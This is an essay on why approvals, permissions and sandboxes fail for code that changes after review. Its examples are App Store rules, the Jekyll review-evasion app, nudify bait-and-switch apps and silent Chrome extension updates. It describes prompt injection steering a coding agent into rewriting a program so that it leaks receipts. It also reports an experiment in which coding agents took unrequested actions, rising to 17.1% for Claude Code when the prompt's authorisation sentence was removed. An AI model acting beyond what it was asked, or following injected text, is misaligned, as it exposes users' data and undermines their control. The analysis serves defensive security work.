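# Sandboxing and Permissions for Programs That Change After Approval

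## What permissions and sandboxes assume about a program

Computer security relies largely on approval. Before a program runs, or before it first uses a camera, a folder or a network connection, the machine's owner, an administrator or an app store decides whether to allow it. The operating system records the decision and applies it from then on. This approach developed when people wrote software slowly and released it in versions, and it works fairly well as long as the program remains similar to the one that was approved. Programs have always changed somewhat after approval, through updates and plug-ins. AI systems now write, extend and rewrite them too, often within minutes, and in many settings the result doesn't need new approval.

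An *approval* is a decision by a person, a store or an administrator that a program may run or may use certain permissions. A *permission* is a recorded right to use a resource, such as a folder, a camera or a network address. A permission can also be limited to one kind of use. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), for example, treats reading a file and writing to it as separate permissions. A *sandbox* is an enforced boundary that limits what a running program can reach, regardless of its code. If a program inside a sandbox tries to open a file outside it, the operating system blocks the attempt, whether the cause is a harmless bug or deliberate theft.

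*Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, distinguishes sandboxes, which limit what a program can access, from approval prompts, which determine when it must stop and ask for approval. A program can have either one without the other.

An *agent* is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or writing and executing code. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent breaks a request into sub-goals, plans a sequence of actions and carries them out through tools, with reasoning in between. The sequence varies by request, so nobody can write it down and approve it beforehand.

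Agents also have a weakness that ordinary programs lack. A language model receives the user's request, the text of a web page and the output of a tool as one stream of input, and nothing in its architecture marks which parts are instructions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) counts this lack of separation among the root causes of the field's problems. It makes *prompt injection* possible, in which an agent wrongly treats text in something it reads as an instruction and follows it. An agent that edits programs can therefore introduce a change that neither its user nor its developer wanted.

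### An expense program

Suppose someone uses a small program to prepare expense claims. It reads scanned receipts from one folder and converts foreign amounts into the home currency, using exchange rates from a currency server. The user has approved two permissions, to read the receipts folder and to contact that server, and a sandbox blocks all other files and addresses. In its original form, the program finds the date, amount and currency on each receipt, sends the server the date and currency code, receives a rate, and does the multiplication itself.

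Some months later, the user asks an agent to make the program cope better with blurred scans. The agent rewrites it to send each whole receipt to the currency server. The agent may have guessed that the server could identify the currency, or a line of text on one of the receipts may have misled it. Either way, every permission check passes, because the new version reads a folder it is allowed to read and contacts a server it is allowed to contact. The company behind the server now receives a record of where the user ate, slept and travelled.

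A program's *control flow* is the order in which its instructions run, and so which actions it takes. Its *data flow* is the path information takes from where the program reads it to where it ends up. Seen from outside, the two versions take much the same actions in the same order, reading a receipt and then contacting the server. Their logs of opened files and network connections would look nearly the same, except for the size of the requests. Their data flow is quite different, but one permission names only a folder and the other only a server, so neither covers sending the folder's contents to the server.

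Ordinary permissions do not control what a program does with data after receiving it, and this gap was already known in 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes "confinement", which means allowing a borrowed program to have access to data while preventing it from releasing that data. They also describe "putting strings on" information, which means keeping some control over data after a program has received it. In their example, a taxpayer gives income figures to a tax adviser and wants to prevent the adviser from passing them on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They found few systems that attempted this, and none that did it completely. This approach is now called information flow control. It labels data by its source and permitted recipients, and enforces those labels as a program computes with the data.

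### Checking every access

The idea behind most sandboxes comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. A panel of specialists concluded that the design had to account for a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any code. Guarding the building and the telephone lines would not help against such a user, so the defence had to be in whatever part of the system controlled the execution of programs.

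The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by any program to use data, a device or another program. One can picture its rules as a table with a row for each subject (a user or a program) and a column for each object (a file, a device or another program). Each cell lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object. When a program tries to write to a file, the monitor looks up the cell and allows or blocks the write. Anderson requires that the monitor be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it on every attempt, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without that analysis and testing, they would have no grounds for believing that it meets the first two requirements.

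The report applies these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time. The hardware acted as a monitor of sorts by keeping a user's program inside its own area of memory. But the program had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the monitor. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it was far too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, for anyone to analyse.

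This design assumes little about the program. The panel expected hostile users to run code that nobody had seen. A monitor that meets the three requirements works as well against a script that an agent wrote a second ago as against an application that a reviewer studied for a month. However, the design takes the table as given. Somebody filled in the cells, usually with a particular program and purpose in mind, and the monitor enforces them without reference to that purpose. In the expense example, both cells are still exactly as the user approved them.

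Saltzer and Schroeder made constant checking a general principle, *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Because checks take time, designers are tempted to store a result and reuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder write that such proposals deserve scepticism, and that if anyone's authority changes, the system must update all the stored results. Unix reuses a result in this way. It checks a program's right to a file when the program opens it, and the program can then go on reading even after the owner has withdrawn permission. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss this situation but find no clean answer, because letting the reader finish may expose sensitive data, while cutting the reader off at once may seriously damage their work.

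An approval given in spring and applied in autumn is also a remembered result, kept for much longer. But the 1975 warning, as worded, is about changes in authority, meaning who may do what, and in the expense example only the program changed. A system could check every access, refresh every stored decision, and still let the receipts leave. Least privilege, another of the paper's principles, limits a program to the permissions its job requires. It doesn't help much here either, because the expense program needed both of the permissions it held.

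### What an approval attaches to

A recorded decision is useful only if the system can identify the program it applies to. Systems do this in several ways, which differ mostly in what happens when the code changes.

| The approval attaches to | How the system recognises the program | What happens when the code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bytes | A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the program's content | The fingerprint no longer matches; the approval lapses until someone renews it |
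| A publisher | A signature made with the publisher's secret key | The approval carries over to whatever the publisher signs next |
| A file name or location | The name stored in the file, or the folder that holds it | The approval carries over to whatever has that name or sits in that folder |
| A web origin | The address that serves the code | The approval carries over to whatever the address serves, at each visit |
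| A user account | The identity of the person who started the program | The approval covers any program that the person runs, old or new |
| A running process | The operating system's own record of a program in execution | Code that the process loads or generates has the same rights until the process ends |

*Hash pinning* ties an approval to a fingerprint of the exact content approved, so any change cancels the approval. *Code signing* is looser. A cryptographic signature shows who issued a program and that its bytes have not changed since, but it does not show what the program does, and the publisher can later sign a different program.

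Administrators use Windows Defender Application Control (since renamed App Control for Business) to decide what may run on an organisation's computers. Microsoft's guide to the feature, *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*, illustrates the trade-off between how specific a rule is and how much work it takes to maintain. Hash rules are the most specific but take the most work, because each update to a program changes its hash and the administrator then has to change the policy. Rules based on a publisher or a file name usually still work after an update. The guide describes an administrator who runs many servers with commercial software, plus one unsigned in-house application that seldom changes. The sensible policy there is to allow the commercial software by publisher and the in-house application by hash, so that only updates to the in-house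 application require a new rule.

That advice assumes that the in-house program rarely changes. If an agent rewrites it every afternoon, the administrator must decide every afternoon whether to approve the new version, and will be under some pressure to replace the hash rule with something looser. Intermediate options do not help much here. One kind of rule accepts a publisher's program at or above a given version number, which blocks old versions with known faults but admits all future ones. Rules based on a folder are weaker than rules based on signatures, as Microsoft concedes, because they depend on who can write to the folder. By default, Windows checks when the program runs that only administrators can write to it.

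Apple's macOS ties permissions to a program's signer for a similar reason. In *Why does my app lose Screen Recording permission after updating (adhoc signature)?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a programmer complained that users had to grant an app permission to record the screen again after each update. Quinn, an Apple support engineer, explained that macOS recognises a program by a rule associated with its signature. The programmer had used an "ad hoc" signature, which has no stable identity behind it, so macOS could not recognise the new version as the same code as the old. Quinn recommended signing with a stable identity, ideally one issued by Apple. "Same code" here means code from the same signer, since the bytes change with each update. Granting permission again was inconvenient, but it also gave users a chance to reconsider their decision after the software had changed. Most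 users would side with the programmer, and they would probably be right when the update comes from a company they already trust.

Accounts and processes are even looser. Traditional Unix gives a program all the rights of the person who runs it, which was reasonable when people mostly ran code that they or their colleagues had written. The expense program could therefore read the user's letters and medical records as well as the receipts, both before and after the rewrite. Phone operating systems and modern desktop sandboxes narrowed these rights by treating each application as a separate subject, but they still have to recognise the application by one of the means in the table.

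The web, by contrast, was never designed around fixed code. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) sets out the *same-origin policy* as an internet standard. Under this policy, a browser sorts content by its origin, which consists of the scheme (such as https), the host name and the port number. Content can interact freely with other content from the same origin but generally cannot read anything from elsewhere. A page's author can also include a script by giving its address, which means trusting whatever that address serves. The browser fetches the script served at that moment and runs it with all the privileges of the page. The operator of the address may have changed the script since yesterday, or may serve a different one to each visitor, and nothing checks it against an earlier version.

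The same-origin policy has allowed billions of people to run constantly changing code from strangers fairly safely, but it trusts whole origins rather than individual pages. A university that hosts all its students' pages under one host name puts them all in the same origin. Barth advises against giving a privilege to one resource in an origin while withholding it from another, because the second can usually obtain it anyway. The policy also restricts reading much more than sending. A page may generally send information to another origin, within limits on the format, because blocking all such requests would stop people from following links. If the expense program were a web page, the same-origin policy alone would not stop it from sending the receipts to servers other than the currency server.

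### When the check and the use come apart

A *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw occurs when a program checks something and then relies on that check after the thing has changed. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) studies a common form of this flaw in Unix programs that run with an administrator's rights on behalf of ordinary users. Before such a program writes to a file for a user, it should make sure that the user has permission to write to it. The program checks the file by name, then uses the name again to open it. If the name has come to refer to a different file in the meantime, the program writes to a file that the check didn't cover. In one of the paper's examples, that file is the system's password file.

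In their analysis, someone can exploit the flaw only if there is an interval between check and use, and someone untrusted can change what the name refers to during that interval. The flaw does not arise when both steps use a file descriptor, which is bound to the file itself rather than to its name.

Bishop and Dilger considered the brief interval between two system calls, but their analysis also applies to approvals that last for years. Here the interval lasts from the approval until each later run of the program, and the name is the publisher, folder or web address to which the approval attaches. Hash pinning corresponds to the file descriptor, because it binds the decision to the program itself. An agent that maintains the program meets the second condition, because its job involves changing what the name refers to and it can do so at any time.

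Agents also add short intervals between tool calls. An agent may read a calendar, spend a second or two reasoning, and book a slot that somebody else has just taken. Lilienthal and Hong studied how common such openings are in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work. From its 97 tasks, they removed those built around prompt injection and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They checked the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and found that in 56 of them, a later call depended on something read by an earlier call staying unchanged. The labelling involved no attacker, so the figure counts openings, not successful attacks.

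The older defences fit badly here because they assume that code runs deterministically, through fixed interfaces and along a well-defined path, and an agent's plan has none of these properties. The two researchers tried adapting them. In the messaging environment, merging a vulnerable pair of calls into one operation cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Finding the pairs automatically went less well. A detector that used the tools' descriptions caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences and 14% in the plans that their own agent produced. Merging is also possible only where check and use can happen together, so it cannot close the gap between a store's review in March and a program's behaviour in November.

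### Why another review does not settle it

The natural response is to review the program again each time it changes, but this has a limit that no reviewer's skill can overcome. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved what is now called *Rice's theorem*: for any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly, in finite time, whether it has that property.

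To sketch the argument with the expense program, suppose a perfect checker could tell, for every program, whether it would ever send out a receipt. Take any program P and build a new one that runs P with its output suppressed, then sends a receipt. The new program sends a receipt if and only if P finishes, so the checker could tell whether P finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

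The theorem rules out an inspection that accepts every safe program, rejects every unsafe one, and always finishes, but people do prove particular programs correct. A checker can also be useful if it is allowed to answer "don't know", or if it rejects everything it cannot prove safe, including some harmless programs. Another option is to write programs in a restricted language for which the question is decidable. Bishop and Dilger show that even the narrower problem of detecting their file flaws is unsolvable in general. Their tool only points out suspicious intervals in the source code, and a human analyst must judge whether each one is dangerous on a given machine.

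A reference monitor avoids this difficulty because it waits until the program attempts an action, then allows or blocks it, without having to predict what the program will do. This is the main argument for using sandboxes rather than inspection when code changes often. However, the monitor checks only the actions that reach it, and in the expense example that action is a permitted connection to a permitted server.

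### Checked once, trusted indefinitely

Rashidi's July 2026 review contains the most direct recent statement of the problem. It covers 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on what the field calls execution security, meaning the boundary between an agent's decisions and the files, network and tools through which it acts. Rashidi searched preprints and the web, followed up new terms and author groups, and checked each candidate's title, authors and claimed contribution on its abstract page. Rashidi then assigned each paper to one of 17 categories according to its main mechanism, and reread the papers to identify the underlying design defect each category addresses, finding four that recur.

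One of the four is that "authorization is checked once and trusted forever." Rashidi finds it at several levels. An agent's permission for one subtask stays valid after the subtask ends. An agent acts on a file or web page that has changed since the agent read it. An application examines an external tool's description when it first discovers the tool and relies on that description at every later call. A user approves a plug-in once, and the approval never expires. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately. The papers on time-of-check to time-of-use and the papers on tool descriptions do not cite one another, although checking again immediately before use, a remedy for the first problem, is an obvious candidate for the second.

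Rashidi classifies nine of the review's 39 papers as responding mainly or jointly to this defect, and five more as responding secondarily. These counts deserve little weight because the labels were assigned by category, so all six papers on access control are counted automatically. The search was also not exhaustive, and Rashidi did not try to reproduce any paper's results. The review presents the four defects as a way to interpret the research, not as a measurement. It is good evidence that the same pattern appears in several separate lines of research, but it provides no evidence about how often deployed systems fail in this way.

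The expense program fits the diagnosis only in part. The user's approval did outlast the code it was given for, but if the system had repeated its permission checks before every run, they would have passed every time. The program fits better with another defect on Rashidi's list, in which a mechanism records whether an action is permitted but not whether the user intended this particular use of it. One of the review's examples is a network request that goes to a permitted destination but whose contents are not what the user meant to send. This can happen without an attacker. Rashidi cites an experiment with 500 test scenarios and roughly 7,500 runs, in which researchers gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted the actions that nobody had requested. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when they removed the sentence in the prompt that stated what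 the agent was authorised to do. The agent already had permission for all of those actions.

Hash pinning would at least have caught the rewrite. The fingerprint would no longer have matched, so the approval would have lapsed and the user would have seen a new request. That request would have listed the same receipts folder and currency server as the first one.

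## Apple's App Store and apps that generate code after review

Before an iPhone app can go on sale in the App Store, Apple's reviewers try its features and compare them with a published rulebook. Their approval therefore covers the app's behaviour as well as its files, unlike a fingerprint, which covers only the files. But an app that writes new programs for its user can gain functions that no reviewer has seen, even though its own files haven't changed since Apple approved them.

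### Review, signature and sandbox

Apple reviews every new app and every update, according to its developer page *App Review*. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to supply a demo account if the app needs a login, keep their servers running during the review, and describe each new feature specifically. *Jekyll on iOS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2013) points out that reviewers work from the compiled program, without its source code. Their review therefore establishes how the app behaved over a few days of testing, with whatever the developer's servers sent it during that time.

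After approval, code signing keeps an app's code from changing. Wang and colleagues report that in 2013 iOS, the iPhone's operating system, ran only programs that Apple had approved and signed. It also stopped ordinary apps from having memory that was both writable and executable, because an app could use such memory to write new machine code and run it unsigned. Apple made an exception for its own browser, Safari, which turns the JavaScript in web pages into machine code to make it run faster.

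When an app starts, iOS chooses its sandbox policy from the special rights the app has declared. In 2013 nearly all third-party apps got the same fairly broad policy. They could use the network and read the user's media library, but they couldn't open other apps' files and could communicate with only a few of the phone's device drivers. iOS asked the user for permission before an app could do certain sensitive things, such as read the contacts or the phone's location.

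Apple's code signing, memory protection and sandbox don't stop an app from gaining new features through an *interpreter*, which reads instructions as data and carries them out. The signature covers the interpreter but not instructions that arrive later. Memory protection doesn't block a script because the script is stored as ordinary data, like a photograph. The sandbox still limits what the script can reach. But to keep the app's features the same as those reviewers saw, Apple needs a written rule and people to enforce it.

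### The rule on downloaded code

Under App Store guideline 2.5.2, apps may not "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features or functionality", whether in the app itself or in others. The guideline also requires apps to stay within their own storage area, which the sandbox enforces, but the ban on new features depends mostly on reviewers noticing a violation.

Apple states the purpose more openly in its Mac App Store rules, which bar apps from downloading code or resources that "significantly change the app from what we see during the review process". The iPhone rule has had different numbers in the guidelines over the years, and *Fixing Section 2.5.2*, an essay on its history, treats the current number as only the latest. Browser makers have a similar ban for extensions.

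Guideline 2.5.2 makes one exception, for apps that teach programming or let students test code. These apps may download code in limited circumstances, as long as it is not used for anything else. The user must be able to see and edit all the source code the app provides. Without this exception, a programming course on an iPad could hardly let students run their exercises.

Guideline 4.7 lets an app offer some kinds of software that are not part of the reviewed program, including mini apps and mini games written in the web languages HTML5 and JavaScript. A messaging app can therefore contain many small shops and games made by other companies. The host app's developer is responsible for all of this software and must provide an index of it. The host app needs Apple's permission to give a mini app access to the phone's native functions, and the user's explicit consent each time it passes data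 or a privacy permission to one. *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* (Sifaoui, 2025) lists external software among the subjects of Apple's November 2025 revision of its rules.

An index only works if the mini apps exist before the user asks for them. When an AI model writes a tool on request for one person, the host has nothing to list until the tool is ready to run. Apple could ask the host to list such tools afterwards, but then nobody could use the index to check them in advance.

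The guidelines also cover "creator content", which people other than the developer make inside an app and which can include casual games. Apple treats it as user content, like videos or articles, provided it doesn't change the host app's core features. So a small game can count as forbidden code, a permitted mini app or content, depending on how it reaches the phone and how the host app presents it.

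Developers run into this uncertainty. In *Rejected for Guideline 2.5.2*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a programmer described an app whose users create and share templates for AI requests. A template consists of text fields, menus and sliders, and the app inserts the user's entries into a prompt and sends it to a server. Apple rejected the app, saying that it "allows users to install apps created by other users". The programmer replied that the app downloads no scripts or executable code, and suspected that the word "install" had misled the reviewer. The programmer may well be right, but each template gives the user a new function and might look much like a small program from the outside.

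### The Jekyll experiment

A written rule works best when reviewers can find an app's new functions. In 2013 Wang and four colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether an app, which they named after Dr Jekyll, could pass review with functions that, in a sense, did not exist yet.

The researchers started from an open-source news reader, News:yc, and made it fetch its news from their own server. They then planted flaws that would later let the server change the order in which the app's instructions ran, and scattered small fragments of code through the program for the rearranged version to use. Apple approved the app after seven days. The researchers downloaded it to their own test devices and immediately withdrew it from the store. Apple's download statistics confirmed that nobody else had installed it.

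The paper illustrates the principle with an imaginary greeting-card app. The app reads the user's address book to send cards to friends, and a separate routine reports failed deliveries to the developer's server. In the program as written, no path leads from the address book to the server, so a reviewer who followed every path would find nothing wrong. After approval, the server sends a message that exploits the planted flaw. The app then reads the address book and jumps straight to the reporting routine, which sends the contacts instead of a failure report. Apple signed every instruction involved, and the signature is still valid because it covers the instructions but not the order in which they run. The expense program has the same weakness, but here a dishonest developer planted it deliberately.

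Without leaving the sandbox or alerting the user, the Jekyll app posted tweets, recorded video, dialled numbers, switched Bluetooth on and off, and read the phone's identity numbers on test devices under both iOS 5 and iOS 6. It could also crash Safari by sending it to a malicious web page. Many of these actions used undocumented system functions that Apple reserves for its own software. Reviewers normally reject an app that calls such functions openly, but this app's calls did not exist until the server assembled them.

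Some attacks worked only on iOS 5, where the app could send email and text messages without the user seeing, and could restart the phone through a flaw in the core of the operating system. In iOS 6, Apple moved the screen on which the user confirms an email or text into a separate process, so the app could no longer press the send button itself. This protection doesn't depend on knowing what an app will do. Apple made the change before the researchers contacted it.

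The sandbox also kept the app out of other apps' files, and iOS would still have refused to run a new, unsigned program. The researchers did not try to take control of the whole phone, though they noted that such an app could be a starting point for someone who had found further flaws in the system.

The researchers disclosed the Jekyll method to Apple in March 2013 and corresponded with the company from then on. Their paper, published that August, reports no fix. They contrast this with a code-signing flaw, found by the security researcher Charlie Miller, that let an approved app generate new machine code while it ran. Apple quickly repaired that specific fault, but the Jekyll app relied on the limits of inspection, which the paper argues a software update could not easily remove.

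One approved app is little evidence of how often Apple's reviewers miss such things, then or now. The researchers also admitted that, to save effort, they had left some fragments as dead code, which a reviewer could perhaps have detected, though they said a more careful author could avoid this. Their stronger argument is theoretical and rests on the same limit as Rice's theorem. They recommended more protection while the app runs. One option is *control-flow integrity*, which checks that a running program follows only the paths set out in its code. Another is to require programming languages that prevent the memory errors the app relied on. Both would make a Jekyll app much harder to build.

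Neither would have much effect on an app with an interpreter, because the interpreter follows its own approved paths even while it runs a script that has just arrived. The researchers also don't claim to have solved the greeting-card case. They write that once the user has let that app read the address book, it is very hard to prevent the app from leaking the information.

### The dispute over app builders

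Unlike the Jekyll researchers, who had to hide their app's new behavior, app builders advertise that they generate new code. With Replit, Vibecode and Anything, a person describes an app in ordinary language and an AI model writes it, a practice often called vibe coding. An app builder on a phone is most useful if the user can try the result there straight away, and guideline 2.5.2 becomes relevant at that step.

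The conflict with Apple developed over 2025 and 2026. Apple blocked updates to Replit and Vibecode. It removed a third app, Anything, then restored it and removed it again. In May 2026 Apple approved an update to Replit. No public account explains why, so other developers cannot tell whether Replit changed its app, Apple changed its interpretation of the rule, or both.

It isn't obvious how guideline 2.5.2 should apply to a builder. On a strict reading, a newly generated app is code that introduces new functionality, so running it inside the builder breaks the rule. On a looser reading, the builder's function is to make and display small apps, which the reviewer saw it do, and each app is content, like a formula in a spreadsheet. The guideline's wording favours the strict reading because it has no exception for code that the user asked for.

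The exception for educational apps only partly fits app builders. A builder could easily let users view and edit all the source code, as the exception requires. But the exception also bars using the code for "other purposes", and someone who generates an app to track their medication intends to use it. Guideline 4.7 would suit these tools better if the generated apps ran as web pages, but the index it requires is designed for a catalogue of apps.

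Sending every generated app through the ordinary review would satisfy the rule but would overwhelm the reviewers. *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026) reports a statement at Apple's June 2026 developer conference that developers were submitting over 1,000 apps every hour. The article's web address has "a week" instead, so the hourly figure is uncertain. If it is correct, developers were submitting roughly 168,000 apps a week, not counting the tools that people generate for themselves and never submit.

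Apple's guidelines suggest that people who only want to show an app to family and friends use Xcode, Apple's programming tool, to install it on a device for free without going through the store. That suits a hobbyist with a Mac, but most people who use app builders chose them to avoid tools like Xcode.

Guideline 2.5.2 has stayed in place since the Replit approval. Apple listed three changes when it revised its guidelines on 16 October 2026, and none of them was to 2.5.2. One concerned apps that change after review, but it was aimed at a different kind of developer.

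### Apps that deceive the reviewer

During 2026, several investigations found apps in the App Store that could produce sexual images of real people without their consent. In *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*, Mendes (2026) writes that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified dozens of these "nudify" apps in January. In April, the group reported that the store's search suggestions and advertisements led users to them.

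Some nudification apps passed App Store review in disguise. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an investigation by Matt Burgess of WIRED into a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains. The apps often claimed to be everyday services, such as language lessons or workout coaches, but under certain conditions they loaded a web interface that let users turn uploaded photos into explicit images. A researcher named Bouchaud took the apps' code apart and found that each newly downloaded app sent its server details including the user's language and where the user had come from. The server replied with an instruction to show either the explicit version or the harmless one. One trigger seemed to be arriving through an advertisement on one of Meta's platforms.

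A reviewer who opened such an app without clicking the advertisement would presumably have seen a language course. This method is much simpler than the Jekyll app's. The approved program contains an ordinary web view (a browser window inside an app), and the developer remotely controls what it shows and to whom.

Apple responded with guideline 2.5.19. Its announcement used the term "bait-and-switch" for apps that misrepresent their purpose during review and reveal harmful capabilities only after approval, according to Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*. Developers who do this risk expulsion from Apple's developer programme as well as removal of the app, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*. *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (2026), from the Japanese technology site すまほん!!,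 reports that the guideline forbids hidden, dormant or undocumented features and requires that an app's functions be clear to both users and reviewers. It also reports that trying to conceal undocumented features in the compiled program, for example by obfuscating the code, is grounds for removing the app or closing the developer's account.

Very little of this was new. Guideline 2.3.1 had already banned hidden, dormant and undocumented features in almost the same terms, and Apple presented the practice as long prohibited in its announcement. Rijo also observes that the wording of the announcement and the guidelines differs slightly, which could matter in a case like the WIRED one. The announcement is about changes in behaviour after approval, while the passage on penalties that すまほん!! describes is about things concealed in the compiled program. In the nudify apps, a server chose between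 the two versions, so inspecting the compiled program would not show which one a particular user would get.

Guideline 2.5.19 applies only when a developer conceals something, so it does not obviously cover an app builder that tells Apple exactly what it does. Guideline 2.5.2 applies whether or not the developer is honest, so an honest builder can comply with 2.5.19 and still break 2.5.2. Replit, Vibecode and Anything were in roughly this position.

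Tsai, who develops Mac software, doubts that the new rule will achieve much. Tsai argues that App Review cannot prevent bait-and-switch and "can only police deceptive behavior after the fact". WIRED's evidence supports this, since the network had apparently been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens in a week, under rules that already forbade them. Punishment afterwards can still deter people, and Rijo's article reports that Apple terminated 193,000 developer accounts in the previous year.

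But punishment on that scale has to be accurate. Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review whom Tsai quotes at length, wrote many of the guidelines and deliberately kept them vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and dishonest developers could not argue their way around the text. Shoemaker now objects that reviewers have begun closing accounts for dishonesty themselves, which used to be the job of a separate fraud team. In one case, the notice to the developer did not include an app, version or date. As an outsider, Shoemaker cannot see Apple's internal checks. But the complaint matters to app builders, because a developer who must guess what guideline 2.5.2 permits has more to lose if a wrong guess can be mistaken for deceit.

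### How much a web view confines

Apple argues for guideline 2.5.2 on the grounds that review means nothing if an app's functions can change afterwards. The nudify network shows that this danger is real and doesn't require any skill in breaking sandboxes. It also shows that the people most likely to cause harm will ignore the rule. Enforcing 2.5.2 strictly against builders that declare their purpose gives Apple no direct protection against apps whose developers lie about what they do.

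A better argument for a strict rule is that it is simple to apply. If no app may run downloaded code that adds features, Apple can remove any app it catches doing so without showing that the new feature was harmful or that the developer meant to deceive. If builders are exempt, a dishonest developer can call an app a builder and claim that the user generated the added code. Apple would then have to investigate each case, and its reviewers already handle a great many submissions.

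Developers reply that generated code in a web view is already confined, because it runs as a web page under the browser's restrictions and inside the sandbox of the surrounding app. People routinely open unreviewed web pages on their phones, and Apple even recommends Safari and the open internet in its guidelines to developers whose ideas do not suit the store. If a generated medication tracker is acceptable in Safari, it is hard to see why the same page would be dangerous inside an app builder.

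The reply is mostly right about reach, provided the app doesn't connect its web view to its own native functions. Such a connection can let a page take a photo or look up a contact through the app. The page can then do more than it could in Safari, and what it can do depends on how carefully the developer designed the connection. Guideline 4.7 requires Apple's permission before a host app exposes native functions to mini apps. A similar condition for app builders would be narrower than 2.5.2 and would address this difference between a web view and a browser. Builders could also avoid the question by opening each finished app in Safari, though that would be less convenient.

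The developers also charge that 2.5.2 protects Apple's business, and Apple certainly has an interest here. Its guidelines require most apps that sell digital features to use Apple's payment system, on which it takes a commission, and they discourage apps that look like a mere storefront for other apps. Somebody who generates a medication tracker inside Replit doesn't need to buy one from the App Store. If users can also share what they generate, the app builder begins to resemble a competing store.

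Two facts suggest that commerce doesn't fully explain the ban. It is older than these app builders, and Apple also applies it to apps distributed outside the App Store. Developers can distribute iPhone apps this way in the European Union and Japan if the apps pass a check called notarization, which uses only some of the guidelines. Those include the ban, guideline 2.5.2, but not the main rule on in-app purchases, so Apple evidently treats the ban as a rule for the platform rather than a term of sale. A sceptic could reply that this also serves Apple's commercial interests by preventing app builders from moving to a rival store, and the published rules don't show which motive weighs more. Apple has not said which change made Replit's app acceptable, so outsiders can't judge whether that change made anybody safer.

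Both sides argue mainly about what generated code can reach, and say less about what it does with information the user willingly gives it. Suppose the expense program were a small web app that Replit had generated on an iPhone. No sandbox would stop it from sending whole receipts to the currency server. Guideline 2.5.19 would not apply, because nobody had hidden anything. Even the consent that guideline 4.7 requires for mini apps would cover only giving the receipts to the app, which the user would gladly have agreed to do.

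## Browser extensions that update under old permissions

A browser extension is a small program that adds features to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or saving passwords. *Work-in-Progress* (2024), a study of Chrome's extension rules, points out that extensions can bypass the same-origin policy that keeps websites apart, and can change the pages their users visit. With enough permissions, an extension can read a bank balance, an unsent email and everything the user types into a search box. Google, like Apple, reviews new programs and updates before it offers them in its store. But the user normally approves an extension only once, at installation, and Chrome then installs newer versions in the background.

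### From the manifest to the silent update

Each extension contains a *manifest* file, where the developer lists the permissions the extension needs. Some permissions name a browser function, such as access to cookies, the browsing history or the list of open tabs. Others, called *host permissions*, name the websites the extension may read and change. A host permission can cover a single site, every site under google.com, or the whole web.

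The developer uploads the extension to the Chrome Web Store. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, every submission goes through a mix of automated and manual checks, usually within a few days. Reviewers look more closely at new developers, powerful permissions and large code changes, and they must verify that the extension needs each permission and uses it appropriately. Unlike Apple's reviewers, who see only a compiled program, they can read most of an extension's code because it is JavaScript. To keep that code readable, Google banned obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to follow (Chromium Blog, 2018).

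When someone installs the extension, Chrome shows short warnings about what its permissions allow. Permissions that Google considers fairly harmless, such as storing the extension's own settings, produce no warning, and a broad warning replaces any narrower ones. For example, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, an extension that can read every site gets no separate warning about seeing the user's open tabs. If the user accepts, Chrome records the permissions as granted.

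Chrome checks for new versions of installed extensions at startup and every few hours, according to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*. It installs a new version without any action from the user once the extension is idle, meaning that its background code has stopped and the user has none of the extension's pages open. If the extension is never idle, Chrome installs the update when the browser restarts.

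### When Chrome asks again

A new version of an extension can list new permissions. According to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, a technical guide from the open-source project behind Chrome, the browser compares the warnings for the new version's permissions with the warnings for those the user has already granted. If the update brings a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts it. Otherwise the update goes ahead. In *Extension new permissions*, a post on a developers' forum, Lobanov (2025) asked whether every added permission would cause a prompt. Oliver Dunk of the Chrome team replied that most permissions with a warning would, unless the user had already consented to something wider.

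Suppose an extension starts with access to one map site, and an update adds a bank's site. That produces a new warning, so Chrome stops and asks the user for approval. If the extension could already read every site, adding the bank produces no new warning and the user sees nothing. Chrome doesn't compare the code, so an extension with that access could change from a tool for recolouring web pages into one for copying bank statements without a new prompt.

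Chrome also keeps a user's approval of a permission after an extension drops it. If version 1 has a permission, version 2 drops it and version 3 restores it, Chrome doesn't prompt anyone who installed version 1. This saves users from answering the same question twice. It also means that a developer could drop a sensitive permission and sell the extension, and the buyer could then restore the permission without a prompt to users who had already approved it.

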